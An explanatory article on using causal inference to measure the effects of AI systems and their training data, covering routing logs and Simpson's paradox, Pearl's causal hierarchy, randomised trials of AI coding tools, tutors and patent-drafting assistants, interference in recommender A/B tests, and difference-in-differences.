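# Can causal inference establish the effects of AI systems and their training data?

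## What a causal question about an AI system is, and what it takes to answer one

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what an action changes, as distinct from what merely tends to accompany it. Researchers developed its methods in medicine, economics and public policy to study actions such as giving a drug or running a job-training scheme, and now apply them to artificial intelligence. For example, a company might ask whether an AI assistant made its staff more productive, or a developer might ask whether a suspected batch of training documents caused a language model to flatter its users.

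Answering either question means working out what the same staff would have produced without the assistant, or how the model would have behaved if the same training run had left out the documents. Observed differences alone cannot settle this. Employees who use the assistant heavily may produce more than those who rarely use it, but perhaps they were faster to begin with. Models trained on the suspect documents may flatter users more than models trained without them, but such models usually differ in many other ways too.

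### The outcome nobody sees

The usual vocabulary comes from the potential outcomes framework. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman, who devised it for randomised experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it in 1974 to observational data, where users, firms or past systems, not the researcher, chose the treatment. The treatment, A, is whatever we want to know the effect of. Here, A = 1 for an employee who has the assistant and A = 0 for one who does not. Each employee has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their output this quarter with the assistant, and Y(0), their output without it. The effect on that employee is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the employee either had the assistant this quarter or did not.

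An employee's output last quarter can't stand in for the missing outcome. Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli (2021), in *From Controlled to Undisciplined Data*, stress that a causal effect compares two outcomes at the same later moment, whereas a before-and-after comparison also picks up whatever else changed in between. Simply studying more people doesn't help either, because each additional employee adds a missing outcome along with an observed one.

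Researchers therefore usually aim at averages. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference in outcomes between everyone in a population having the treatment and no one having it. It is one estimand, meaning the exact quantity a study tries to learn. A firm deciding whether to renew its licences may care about a different one, the average effect among the people who actually have the assistant, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], while a firm deciding whom to train next wants the average for a particular job or level of experience. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for checking whether a claim specifies its estimand. A claim such as "AI makes programmers faster" omits nearly all the details it should give, which are the population and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison condition, the period,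 and the size of the change with its uncertainty.

When the question concerns training documents, the unit is a training run. Y(1) is some measure of flattery in the model trained with the documents, and Y(0) is the same measure in the model trained without them. The missing outcome is more accessible than it is for a person, since a developer with enough money can train again without the documents. Two runs on identical data can still produce somewhat different models by chance, so the estimand is again an average, this time over runs.

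### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two comparisons. E[Y | A = 1] is average output among employees who have the assistant. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is what average output would be if someone gave the assistant to every employee, and it means the same as E[Y(1)].

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three equations. Background characteristics X, such as skill and motivation, come from outside the system. X and chance determine the treatment A, which is whether a person gets the assistant. X, A and chance then determine the outcome Y. Replacing the equation for A with A = 1, and leaving the other two unchanged, gives the outcome under do(A = 1). Skill no longer affects who gets the assistant, so any difference in Y between do(A = 1) and do(A = 0) comes from A.

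This surgery relies on the other equations staying the same, and they may not. For instance, treatment can change how people measure the outcome. If managers who hand out a coding assistant also start judging output by the amount of code, the equation for Y changes along with A.

### Four assumptions and a formula

Inferring E[Y | do(A = a)] from E[Y | A = a] without an experiment requires assumptions, four in the standard case.

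The treatment must be well defined, so that Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. This means the outcome we observe for someone with treatment a is that person's potential outcome under a, however they came to have the treatment. A textbook example that fails this requirement is the "effect of obesity" on heart disease, because people become obese, or stop being obese, in many ways that may affect the heart differently. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) discusses a weaker requirement, called treatment-variation irrelevance, which allows versions of the treatment to differ as long as the potential outcomes do not.

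"Access to an AI assistant" meets both standards poorly. The vendor may replace the underlying model halfway through a study, so *Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to fix the version. What a user receives also depends partly on the user. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot and then asks their opinion of democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot soon gets it to respond civilly, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given the rude chatbot but not, by itself, the effect of having a rude conversation, because the participants' character shaped the conversation and probably their opinions too. Likewise, randomly assigning access to a workplace assistant does not by itself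 identify the effect of working with it in a particular way.

There must be no interference, meaning that each person's outcome Y_i depends only on that person's own treatment A_i. Vaccines violate this assumption because my vaccination also protects you. The assumption also fails in an office where a worker who has the assistant shares its output with a colleague who doesn't, or where the two compete for the same bonus.

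There must be no unmeasured confounding. A confounder influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The assumption is that, among units with the same recorded characteristics X, treatment is as good as random: A ⊥ Y(a) | X, where ⊥ means independence. Dominici and colleagues note that no data can test this, because Y(1) is missing for the people who went untreated. Judging whether it is plausible requires knowing how treatment was assigned. They give the example of a "perfect doctor" who prescribes a drug to exactly the patients it will help, so that treatment depends on the potential outcomes themselves. Software that chooses the best AI model for each request is meant to do the same, and the assumption then holds only if the log contains everything relevant that the software used to choose.

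The last assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of unit had some chance of each treatment, or P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs. Unlike confounding, overlap is something researchers can check by estimating those probabilities and looking for values near zero.

Together the four assumptions give the adjustment formula:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] P(X = x)

The derivation starts with the overall average of Y(a), which is the average within each group x, weighted by how common the group is. Within a group, treatment is as good as random, so the average of Y(a) among units that received a equals its average in the whole group. For units that received a, Y(a) is the observed Y. Overlap guarantees that every group contains such units, and the absence of interference gives Y(a) a single meaning.

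### A worked example: two models and a router

A router is a program that decides which of several language models answers each query, typically to save money by reserving the large, expensive model for the queries that need it. Suppose a log holds 2,000 queries, half hard and half easy, and the router sent most of the hard ones to the large model. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | Hard queries | Easy queries | Raw success | Adjusted to an even mix |
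|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 480 of 800 (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 77.5% |
| Small model | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 65% |

The small model's raw success rate is 13 points higher than the large model's, even though the large model does better on both hard and easy queries. The raw rates weight each model's results by the mix of queries it received, which gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67% for the large model and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80% for the small one. The adjustment formula weights both models' results by the mix in the whole log, which is half hard and half easy. This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5% for the large model and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% for the small one, an average treatment effect of 12.5 points in favour of the large model.

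Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In an example from Dominici and colleagues, 83% of people who adopted a dog have severe depression symptoms a year later, compared with 78% of those who did not. Yet adopters do better both among people who began with severe symptoms and among those who began with mild ones. The overall comparison favors non-adopters because people with severe symptoms were more likely to adopt a dog.

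The table also shows why the estimand matters. The large model's advantage is 20 points on hard queries and 5 on easy ones. Its average advantage is 8 points over the queries the small model handled, which is the relevant figure for a developer considering retiring the small model. Over the queries the large model handled, the average is 17 points.

Now suppose nobody recorded difficulty. The log shows only which model answered each query and whether the answer succeeded. The large model succeeded 670 times in a thousand and the small model 800. A router that favoured the large model for hard queries could have produced this log even if the large model is better. A router that chose between the models at random could also have produced it, if the small model really is 13 points better. The two cases call for opposite decisions, and we could not tell from the log which one we were in. Recording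 difficulty would not always solve the problem. If the router had sent every hard query to the large model, there would be no data on the small model's success with hard queries, and we could not compute the formula.

Real routing logs look much like this. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router from records that contain, for each query, only the outcome of the model that answered it. They assume overlap, no interference and no unmeasured confounding, and use a numerical summary of the query's text as X. On public benchmarks, they found that ignoring how the earlier system had picked models led to inaccurate estimates and substantially worse routing. Off-policy estimators, the tools for such logs, build on the adjustment formula. A developer can avoid missing outcomes by running every model on every query, but Tsiourvas and colleagues object that this costs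 too much and that the results go out of date as new models appear. It also works only for outcomes that a developer can score offline, because reading one answer affects how a user responds to another.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with one made-up population of patients. In its example, a drug helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have.

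At the level of association, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. At the level of intervention, 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were, so the drug lowers survival on average. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened to patients whose outcomes are already known if their treatment had been different. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died of it, so the doctors were generally right not to treat these two groups.

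*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which look back at what has already happened, from interventional ones, which usually look ahead. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. Intervening to make you call tails instead of heads has no effect on your winnings on average, but given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

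Many complaints about AI systems raise a counterfactual question, such as whether a particular user would have come to harm without the chatbot. Even a perfect experiment does not generally answer this, because it shows how outcomes are distributed with and without the chatbot, but not which outcomes belong to the same person. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering such a question requires a model of the mechanism that produces the outcome, or at least some known properties of that mechanism. Without these, researchers can often still calculate bounds on the answer.

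Bareinboim and colleagues proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which says that for almost every system, information at one level does not determine the answers at the levels above. The exceptions have probability zero if one draws systems at random. In one of their examples, half of a group of patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two facts are statistically independent. The treatment may well do nothing, but the same data would also arise if the patients fell into four equally common types. Two types recover whether or not they are treated, and one of these takes the treatment. A third type takes it and never recovers. The fourth would recover if treated but never takes the treatment. Each combination of treatment and recovery would still contain a quarter of the patients, yet treating everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters.

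The theorem shows that causal inference from observational data needs something besides the data. It does not make such inference impossible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, writing that neither data nor causal assumptions alone can determine the effects of interventions. In the router example, the table was the data, and the assumption was that difficulty is the only thing that influenced both the routing and the success rate. The conclusion depended on that assumption as much as on the 2,000 queries.

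### Why more data may not help

Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the available data determine a single value for the estimand. Estimation is the separate step of computing that value from a finite and often messy sample. People who work with very large datasets are prone to confuse the two because a large sample solves many estimation problems.

Without its difficulty labels, the router log gives only the raw gap, which is 13 points in the small model's favour. With 1,000 queries per model, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 17 points. With a million queries per model, it runs from about 12.9 to 13.1. Neither interval contains the true effect, which is 12.5 points in the other direction, so the larger log only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

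The same thing happens when the measurement is biased. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses another language model to judge answers. If the judge favours long answers and nobody has collected unbiased human ratings, a change that makes answers longer will look like an improvement whether or not users benefit. Scoring more answers with the same judge makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

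Even when an effect is identified, it can be hard to estimate. X took two values in the table, but in practice it is the full text of a prompt, perhaps with a conversation history and retrieved documents attached. No two queries share the same value, so there are no cells to average over. Analysts instead have to model how the old system chose and how outcomes depend on context, and errors in those models can affect the final estimate. Frauen and colleagues recommend methods that limit the effect of these errors, but the methods can't correct for a confounder missing from the log.

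### How much of AI development is causal?

Frauen and colleagues argue that many of the decisions in building a language model are causal questions, and that developers would do better to treat them as such. They use the same setup as above, with a context X, a choice A and an outcome Y. The choice may be a prompt template, a routing rule, the amount of material a system retrieves before it answers, or the training data. When developers assemble pre-training data from sources such as books, code and forums, the proportions are the treatment and the model's later performance is the outcome. Data filters are also treatments, and they can have unintended effects. For example, a filter for toxic text may disproportionately remove text in dialect.

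They argue that developers constantly need to know what would have happened under another choice, which is a causal question by definition. They also argue that the available evidence is mostly observational, since past systems chose which model answered, annotators labelled only some of the outputs, and automated judges scored the rest. Developers often can't afford to fully retrain a model on every candidate data mixture, so they rely on rules of thumb or small-scale experiments.

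The first part is hard to dispute. Whether causal methods then improve on ordinary practice is an empirical question. Frauen and colleagues offer a research agenda without new experiments, and they rely on results like the one on routing. Their own examples also show how often identification is in doubt. An auditor investigating why a model behaves harmfully might try to infer from its outputs what objective its training instilled. But several objectives can produce identical outputs during training and very different ones in new conditions, so the outputs alone may not reveal which objective the model has. Even for routing, the most developed case, Frauen and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context capture enough to remove confounding.

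A developer who still controls the router can avoid that question by sending a small share of queries to a model picked at random. Difficulty doesn't influence which model answers those queries, even if no one recorded it.

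## Randomised trials of deployed AI systems

A developer who randomly assigns some queries to different models is running a small randomised trial. More generally, a researcher recruits people or tasks and uses random numbers to decide which of them get the AI system. Skill, motivation and difficulty still affect the outcome, but they can't affect a random number, so treatment is independent of the potential outcomes (A ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1))). The average outcome among the treated, E[Y | A = 1], therefore equals E[Y(1)], and the average among the untreated, E[Y | A = 0], equals E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect, and the researcher doesn't have to list confounders or explain why people take up AI. Overlap also holds because the researcher sets the probabilities of treatment.

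Randomisation does not help satisfy the other two assumptions. The treatment may still be poorly defined, and one person's treatment may still change another's outcome. Random assignment also balances the groups only on average, so in a small trial one group can get harder tasks by chance. It covers only the people and tasks that enter the trial and stay in it.

### A slowdown among experienced programmers

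*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do real work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

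The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. A survey of the programmers after the work would therefore have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

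Random assignment can still leave groups unequal by chance, as happened in the same study. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks assigned to the AI group were somewhat harder, judging by forecasts the programmers made before the assignment. Adjusting for those forecasts reduced the estimate to 19%. Unlike confounding, this kind of imbalance shrinks as the sample grows.

METR also defined the tasks before randomising them. Earlier field studies had measured output by counting lines of code or code submissions, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish, so a study that counted lines could have reported a large gain.

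Becker and colleagues stress, though, that they estimated the effect in a narrow setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects were old and large, with strict quality standards. The slowdown was greater on the tasks the programmers knew best. The same tools might well have sped up someone starting a small project from scratch.

### People who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools and more than 800 tasks, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR (2026) warned that these figures were an unreliable guide to the true effect.

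The main problem was that more programmers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably increased refusals. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding some tasks back. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A participant in the first trial described something similar in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the problem was not entirely new.

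This selection changes which tasks the average covers, but the comparison between the tasks that entered the trial is still valid. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the time for three quarters of a programmer's work by 4%, and for the remaining quarter by 60%. The average cut, weighted by time, is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 60% = 18%. If the programmer submits only the first kind of task, a perfectly randomised trial will give an estimate of 4%, so a modest amount of selection can hide most of an effect.

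Dropout after random assignment is a more serious problem, because the groups are no longer comparable. In the second trial, some programmers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to "no AI", and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it was, and the trial would underestimate how much AI helps.

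METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that programmers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Participants' reports seem to support the direction of these conclusions, but the size of the speedup is harder to infer because there are no measurements for the missing tasks. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

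METR has considered several other designs. More people might comply with shorter, more intensive experiments that pay better. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but it would be less realistic than the original trial. Randomising programmers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always or never with AI, would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it would require the control group to give up AI altogether, which would lead to more refusals, and the trial could no longer compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

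### Access, use and the people in between

Participants who stay in a trial don't always follow their random assignment. In METR's 2025 trial, labelled screen recordings showed that programmers did not use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where they could have, and 54 recordings contained three instances of cheating.

The standard approach is to compare the groups as randomised, whether or not people used AI. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in mean outcomes E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0], where Z = 1 for those offered AI and Z = 0 for the rest. Comparing people who used AI with those who didn't would bring back confounding, because people chose whether to use it. METR's 19% is the intention-to-treat effect of allowing AI, which is what an employer wants to know when deciding whether to permit a tool.

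Someone who wants the effect of using AI needs a further step. Divide people into those who would use AI whatever their group, those who would never use it, and "compliers", who use it if and only if the trial gives it to them. Assume that nobody does the reverse, and that the assignment affects the outcome only through use. Then the assignment changes nothing for the always-users and never-users, so the whole intention-to-treat effect comes from the compliers:

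effect of the offer = share of compliers × effect on compliers

The share of compliers is the difference in usage between the two groups, P(A = 1 | Z = 1) − P(A = 1 | Z = 0). If we treat METR's recordings as rough usage rates of 84% and 6%, the share is 78%. The slowdown among compliers is then about 19% / 0.78, or 24%, if their tasks would otherwise have taken about as long as the rest.

Correcting for non-compliance gets harder as more of the control group uses AI. If 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the controls use it, 30% of participants are compliers, who use AI only if assigned to it. The intention-to-treat effect is then 30% of the effect on compliers, and a trial needs about eleven times as many people to detect it (1/0.3²) as it would with perfect compliance. The corrected estimate also excludes people who would use AI in either group, who often have the most to gain or lose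 from it.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found effects in opposite directions. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. The stronger pupils gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

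The third trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose pupils to use Khan Academy, a website of maths exercises and lessons, during their daily remedial sessions. The site came with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, set up to coach pupils instead of giving them answers. Pupils seldom used Khanmigo, and they made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

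*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a tutor that may have helped struggling middle schoolers with an assistant that undermined college students' engagement. The trials needn't contradict each other, because they differed in their pupils, their tools, how the tools were used in teaching, and the alternative each tool was compared with. The results may differ because teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, or because of the pupils' age or how much good teaching they would have had otherwise. No one randomised these differences between the trials, so comparing their results is an observational exercise with three data points.

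Pupils in the treatment group of the Tennessee trial got exercises, video lessons, a timetable for using them and a chatbot, so the trial can identify the effect of the whole package but not of the chatbot alone. The complier formula doesn't solve this problem. Dividing by the share of pupils who used Khanmigo assumes that the assignment worked only through Khanmigo, but it also gave pupils maths exercises to practise. Separating the two effects would take a third group with Khan Academy and no AI tutor. Adding that group would require more schools or reduce precision, and pupils used the tutor so little that the difference might be too small to detect anyway.

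In workplace trials, "AI access" usually means a model, the software around it, some training and perhaps a library of tested prompts. The result is the effect of all of these together, so a firm that buys only the model, rather than the same bundle, can't apply it directly.

### Better patents, and perhaps better lawyers

Most trials measure what people produce while using AI. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people become more capable themselves, following 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms over three months. Google paid for the work and supplied the tool, an experimental writing assistant called InFlow. Within each firm, the researchers randomised more and less experienced lawyers separately, assigning two to the AI group for every one in the control group. This put 90 lawyers in the AI group and 43 in the control group.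 The AI group got InFlow, training in how to use it, and a set of prompts for patent work.

About ten days in, every lawyer was asked to write part of a patent application for a fictional invention, and the AI group could use InFlow. After about 90 days, they did a harder task of the same kind. Everyone then reviewed a draft containing planted errors, without AI. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, two lawyers picked at random from a panel of six scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. The two reviewers' scores correlated only moderately, at 0.47 to 0.59, which suggests that even specialists judge patent drafts inconsistently.

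Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at ten days and 0.38 higher at 90 days. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved more than senior lawyers. On the unaided review, senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations above the senior controls, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong results and more weak ones among the juniors.

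Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, quotes Autor warning young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". The trial supports this warning only weakly. Only 24 junior lawyers completed the unaided review, 7 of them controls. With groups of 17 and 7, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/17 + 1/7), or 0.45 standard deviations, so a 95% interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would be compatible with juniors gaining as much as seniors did, or losing as much. The two-to-one assignment made the estimate less precise. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the trial's public registration, explains that the larger AI group suited recruitment limits and Google's "product user acquisition goals".

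Dropout looks less worrying. In the AI group, 62 of the 90 lawyers (69%) completed the review, as did 29 of the 43 controls (67%). Similar rates don't prove that similar people left, but there is no sign here of METR's problem with people who refused to work without AI. The registered rule against controls using AI applied only during the experimental tasks, which helps. But it also means that some controls may have used other AI tools in their daily work, which would make any difference in skill harder to detect.

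As with drafting, studies find that AI helps students while they use it, but its effects afterwards are unclear. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found gains in maths practice, programming and writing while students had AI, and mixed effects once they had to work without it. Much of this research consists of short experiments, some only 20 minutes long. By November 2026, a second review, from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, had counted 52 causal papers, up from 20 in the first. Five of the new studies of students took place in US schools.

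How people use AI may explain some of the mixed results. In Reyes's randomised experiment on essay writing, students who had AI generate text wrote better essays at first, but the gain disappeared when they no longer had the AI. Students who used it to explain concepts had larger gains a week later, when they wrote unaided. But the experiment randomised only access to the AI. As with the rude chatbot, participants chose how to use it, and the students who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

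### When the model changes before the results arrive

A trial that lasts long enough to measure skill also gives the product time to change. The patent experiment ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and Google updated InFlow several times during that period, including switching its default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimates therefore average over several versions. The slight rise from 0.34 to 0.38 is also hard to interpret, because by the second test the lawyers had more practice, the tool had changed and the task was harder. Google moved InFlow's features into other tools, so it never released InFlow as a separate product.

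Testing a single fixed version of an AI system would give a cleaner estimate, but customers may no longer be able to get that version. Researchers can instead define the treatment as access to whatever version the vendor currently offers. This is closer to what a firm buys, but the effect depends on when the trial took place. METR's two trials began about six months apart, and the estimate for programmers who took part in both went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. Selection, chance and better tools could all have contributed, and researchers can't tell from the data how much each mattered.

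Users' behaviour can also change. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at universities and technology companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the example of a two-week test of a coding agent that covers routine debugging. After launch, users start giving it whole migrations from one code base to another. Analysts can reweight the results if debugging becomes more or less common, but they can't use reweighting to estimate the effect on migrations, which the test never included. Early versions can also affect later results, because a user put off by a poor first model may not come back to try the better one.

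### One person's treatment, another person's outcome

With interference, a person's potential outcome depends on everyone's treatment and becomes Y_i(a_1, …, a_n), where n is the number of people. A company deciding whether to launch a system wants to know the average of Y_i(1, …, 1) − Y_i(0, …, 0), which compares a world where everyone has the system with one where nobody does. In an ordinary trial, some people have the system and others don't, so neither world occurs.

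Tests of recommendation algorithms can be badly misleading when the old and new algorithms learn from each other's data. In an A/B test, a video site or shop gives a new recommender to a random half of users. Both recommenders keep learning during the test, commonly from one shared pool of clicks. Suppose the new recommender explores by showing users unfamiliar items to find out what they like. It loses some clicks at first but produces informative data, which the old recommender also learns from.

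In a hypothetical example, the old recommender alone gets clicks on 20% of its suggestions. Exploring lowers a recommender's click rate by 1 percentage point. Training data from exploration raises either recommender's click rate by 3 points if half the users generate it, and by 4 points if all of them do.

| | Old recommender | New recommender | Apparent effect of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with shared data | 20 + 3 = 23% | 20 − 1 + 3 = 22% | −1 point |
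| Each running alone on the whole site | 20% | 20 − 1 + 4 = 23% | +3 points |

A randomised test can lead a company to reject the better of two recommender systems if both learn from all users' data. The old recommender's users then benefit from the new one's exploration, so the test can understate the new one's advantage. This can happen even when randomisation works perfectly, and adding users doesn't fix it. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan et al., 2025) calls this symbiosis bias, studies it in simulations and reports signs of it in a large A/B test on a real platform. Chatbot developers risk the same bias if they compare two models while training both on feedback from all users.

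In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some of about 23,000 consenting Facebook users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The trial lasted three months around the 2020 US presidential election. People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment is disputed because of a change to the platform as a whole.

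Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, objected that Facebook had introduced emergency measures after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures changed the algorithmic feed, which was the control condition, and reduced the misinformation in it. The same comparison might have come out differently in an ordinary month, so it may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

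The objection doesn't invalidate the randomisation, so the trial still estimates the difference between the two feeds during those months, but it can't establish what Facebook's algorithm normally does. Interference makes even that narrower estimate harder to interpret, because what appears in a chronological feed depends on what friends post and share, and most of those friends still had the algorithmic feed. If the emergency measures stopped a false story from reaching them, they couldn't pass it on to people in the chronological group. And if Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed, publishers and users would probably start posting differently, which no trial of a few thousand accounts could reveal.

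### Bigger units, separate data and long holdouts

One remedy is cluster randomisation, which randomises groups of people who affect each other, such as schools, offices or circles of friends. It works to the extent that interference stays inside the groups. The estimates are less precise because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.8, so a trial of 3,000 pupils in 100 classes is about as precise as one of 440 pupils randomised individually. On a social network, there may be no way to divide people into groups that don't affect each other.

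For recommenders, a company can instead train each algorithm only on data from its own users. In the invented example, this stops the old recommender from learning from the new one's exploration. But each algorithm then learns from half as much data, and in a test on 1% of users the new one would learn from only 1% of it. If the new algorithm needs a lot of data to work well, the test will still underrate it. Brennan and colleagues found that this design and cluster randomisation both reduced symbiosis bias in their simulations, but both introduced other problems. They also tried dividing the items as well as the users, so that each algorithm has its own catalogue, but this leaves every user with fewer items to choose from.

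Measuring effects that build up slowly calls for a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old system for months after everyone else has moved. Chou and colleagues put holdouts at the top of their "evidence ladder" as the way to measure long-term cumulative impact. The company has to keep the old system running, and people in the holdout miss improvements, including any that make the product safer. If the company ships ten updates in the meantime, the comparison gives only their combined effect. A holdout also doesn't remove interference, because its members still talk to, work with and read posts by people who have the new system.

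## Natural experiments and before-and-after comparisons of AI adoption

Most organisations that adopt AI do not randomise who gets it or keep a holdout group. They buy a tool, give it to staff and look at output some months later. To estimate the tool's effect, researchers need a comparison group that got it later or not at all, whose outcomes can suggest what would have happened without it. When something outside users' control, such as a phased rollout or a government ban, determines who has access, researchers call the situation a natural experiment.

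### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to one of its two customer-support offices. The invented figures below are issues resolved per agent per hour.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the assistant | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Office without it | 2.5 | 2.8 | +0.3 |

The first office improved by 0.6, but perhaps queries got easier everywhere. After the rollout it is still 0.2 slower than the other office, but it started out 0.5 slower. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting the second office's change from the first's, which gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. With T for the treated group and C for the comparison group, the estimate is:

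(Ȳ_T,after − Ȳ_T,before) − (Ȳ_C,after − Ȳ_C,before)

This identifies the average effect on the treated group, E[Y_after(1) − Y_after(0) | A = 1], if the treatment doesn't affect the comparison group, if nobody changes their behaviour before the treatment starts, and if the parallel-trends assumption holds:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | A = 1] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | A = 0]

The assumption is that both offices would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The first office would then have gone from 2.0 to 2.3, which is 0.3 below its actual 2.6. The offices may differ in skill, or in ways nobody recorded, as long as the gap between them would have stayed constant without the assistant.

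As with the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, no data can confirm that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the AI assistant. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier periods. Parallel earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out another change at the same time, such as a new manager joining one group in the month it adopted the assistant.

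The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. If the first office would have improved by 12%, as the second did, it would have reached 2.24, and the effect is 0.36. When two groups start at different levels and the comparison group changes, trends can't be parallel in both absolute and percentage terms, so researchers have to decide which is more believable.

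### When people get AI at different times

Companies often introduce a tool team by team. Researchers can then compare agents who get it in March with agents who will get it in June, and do the same for every later group. With many start dates, a single coincidence is less likely to look like an effect.

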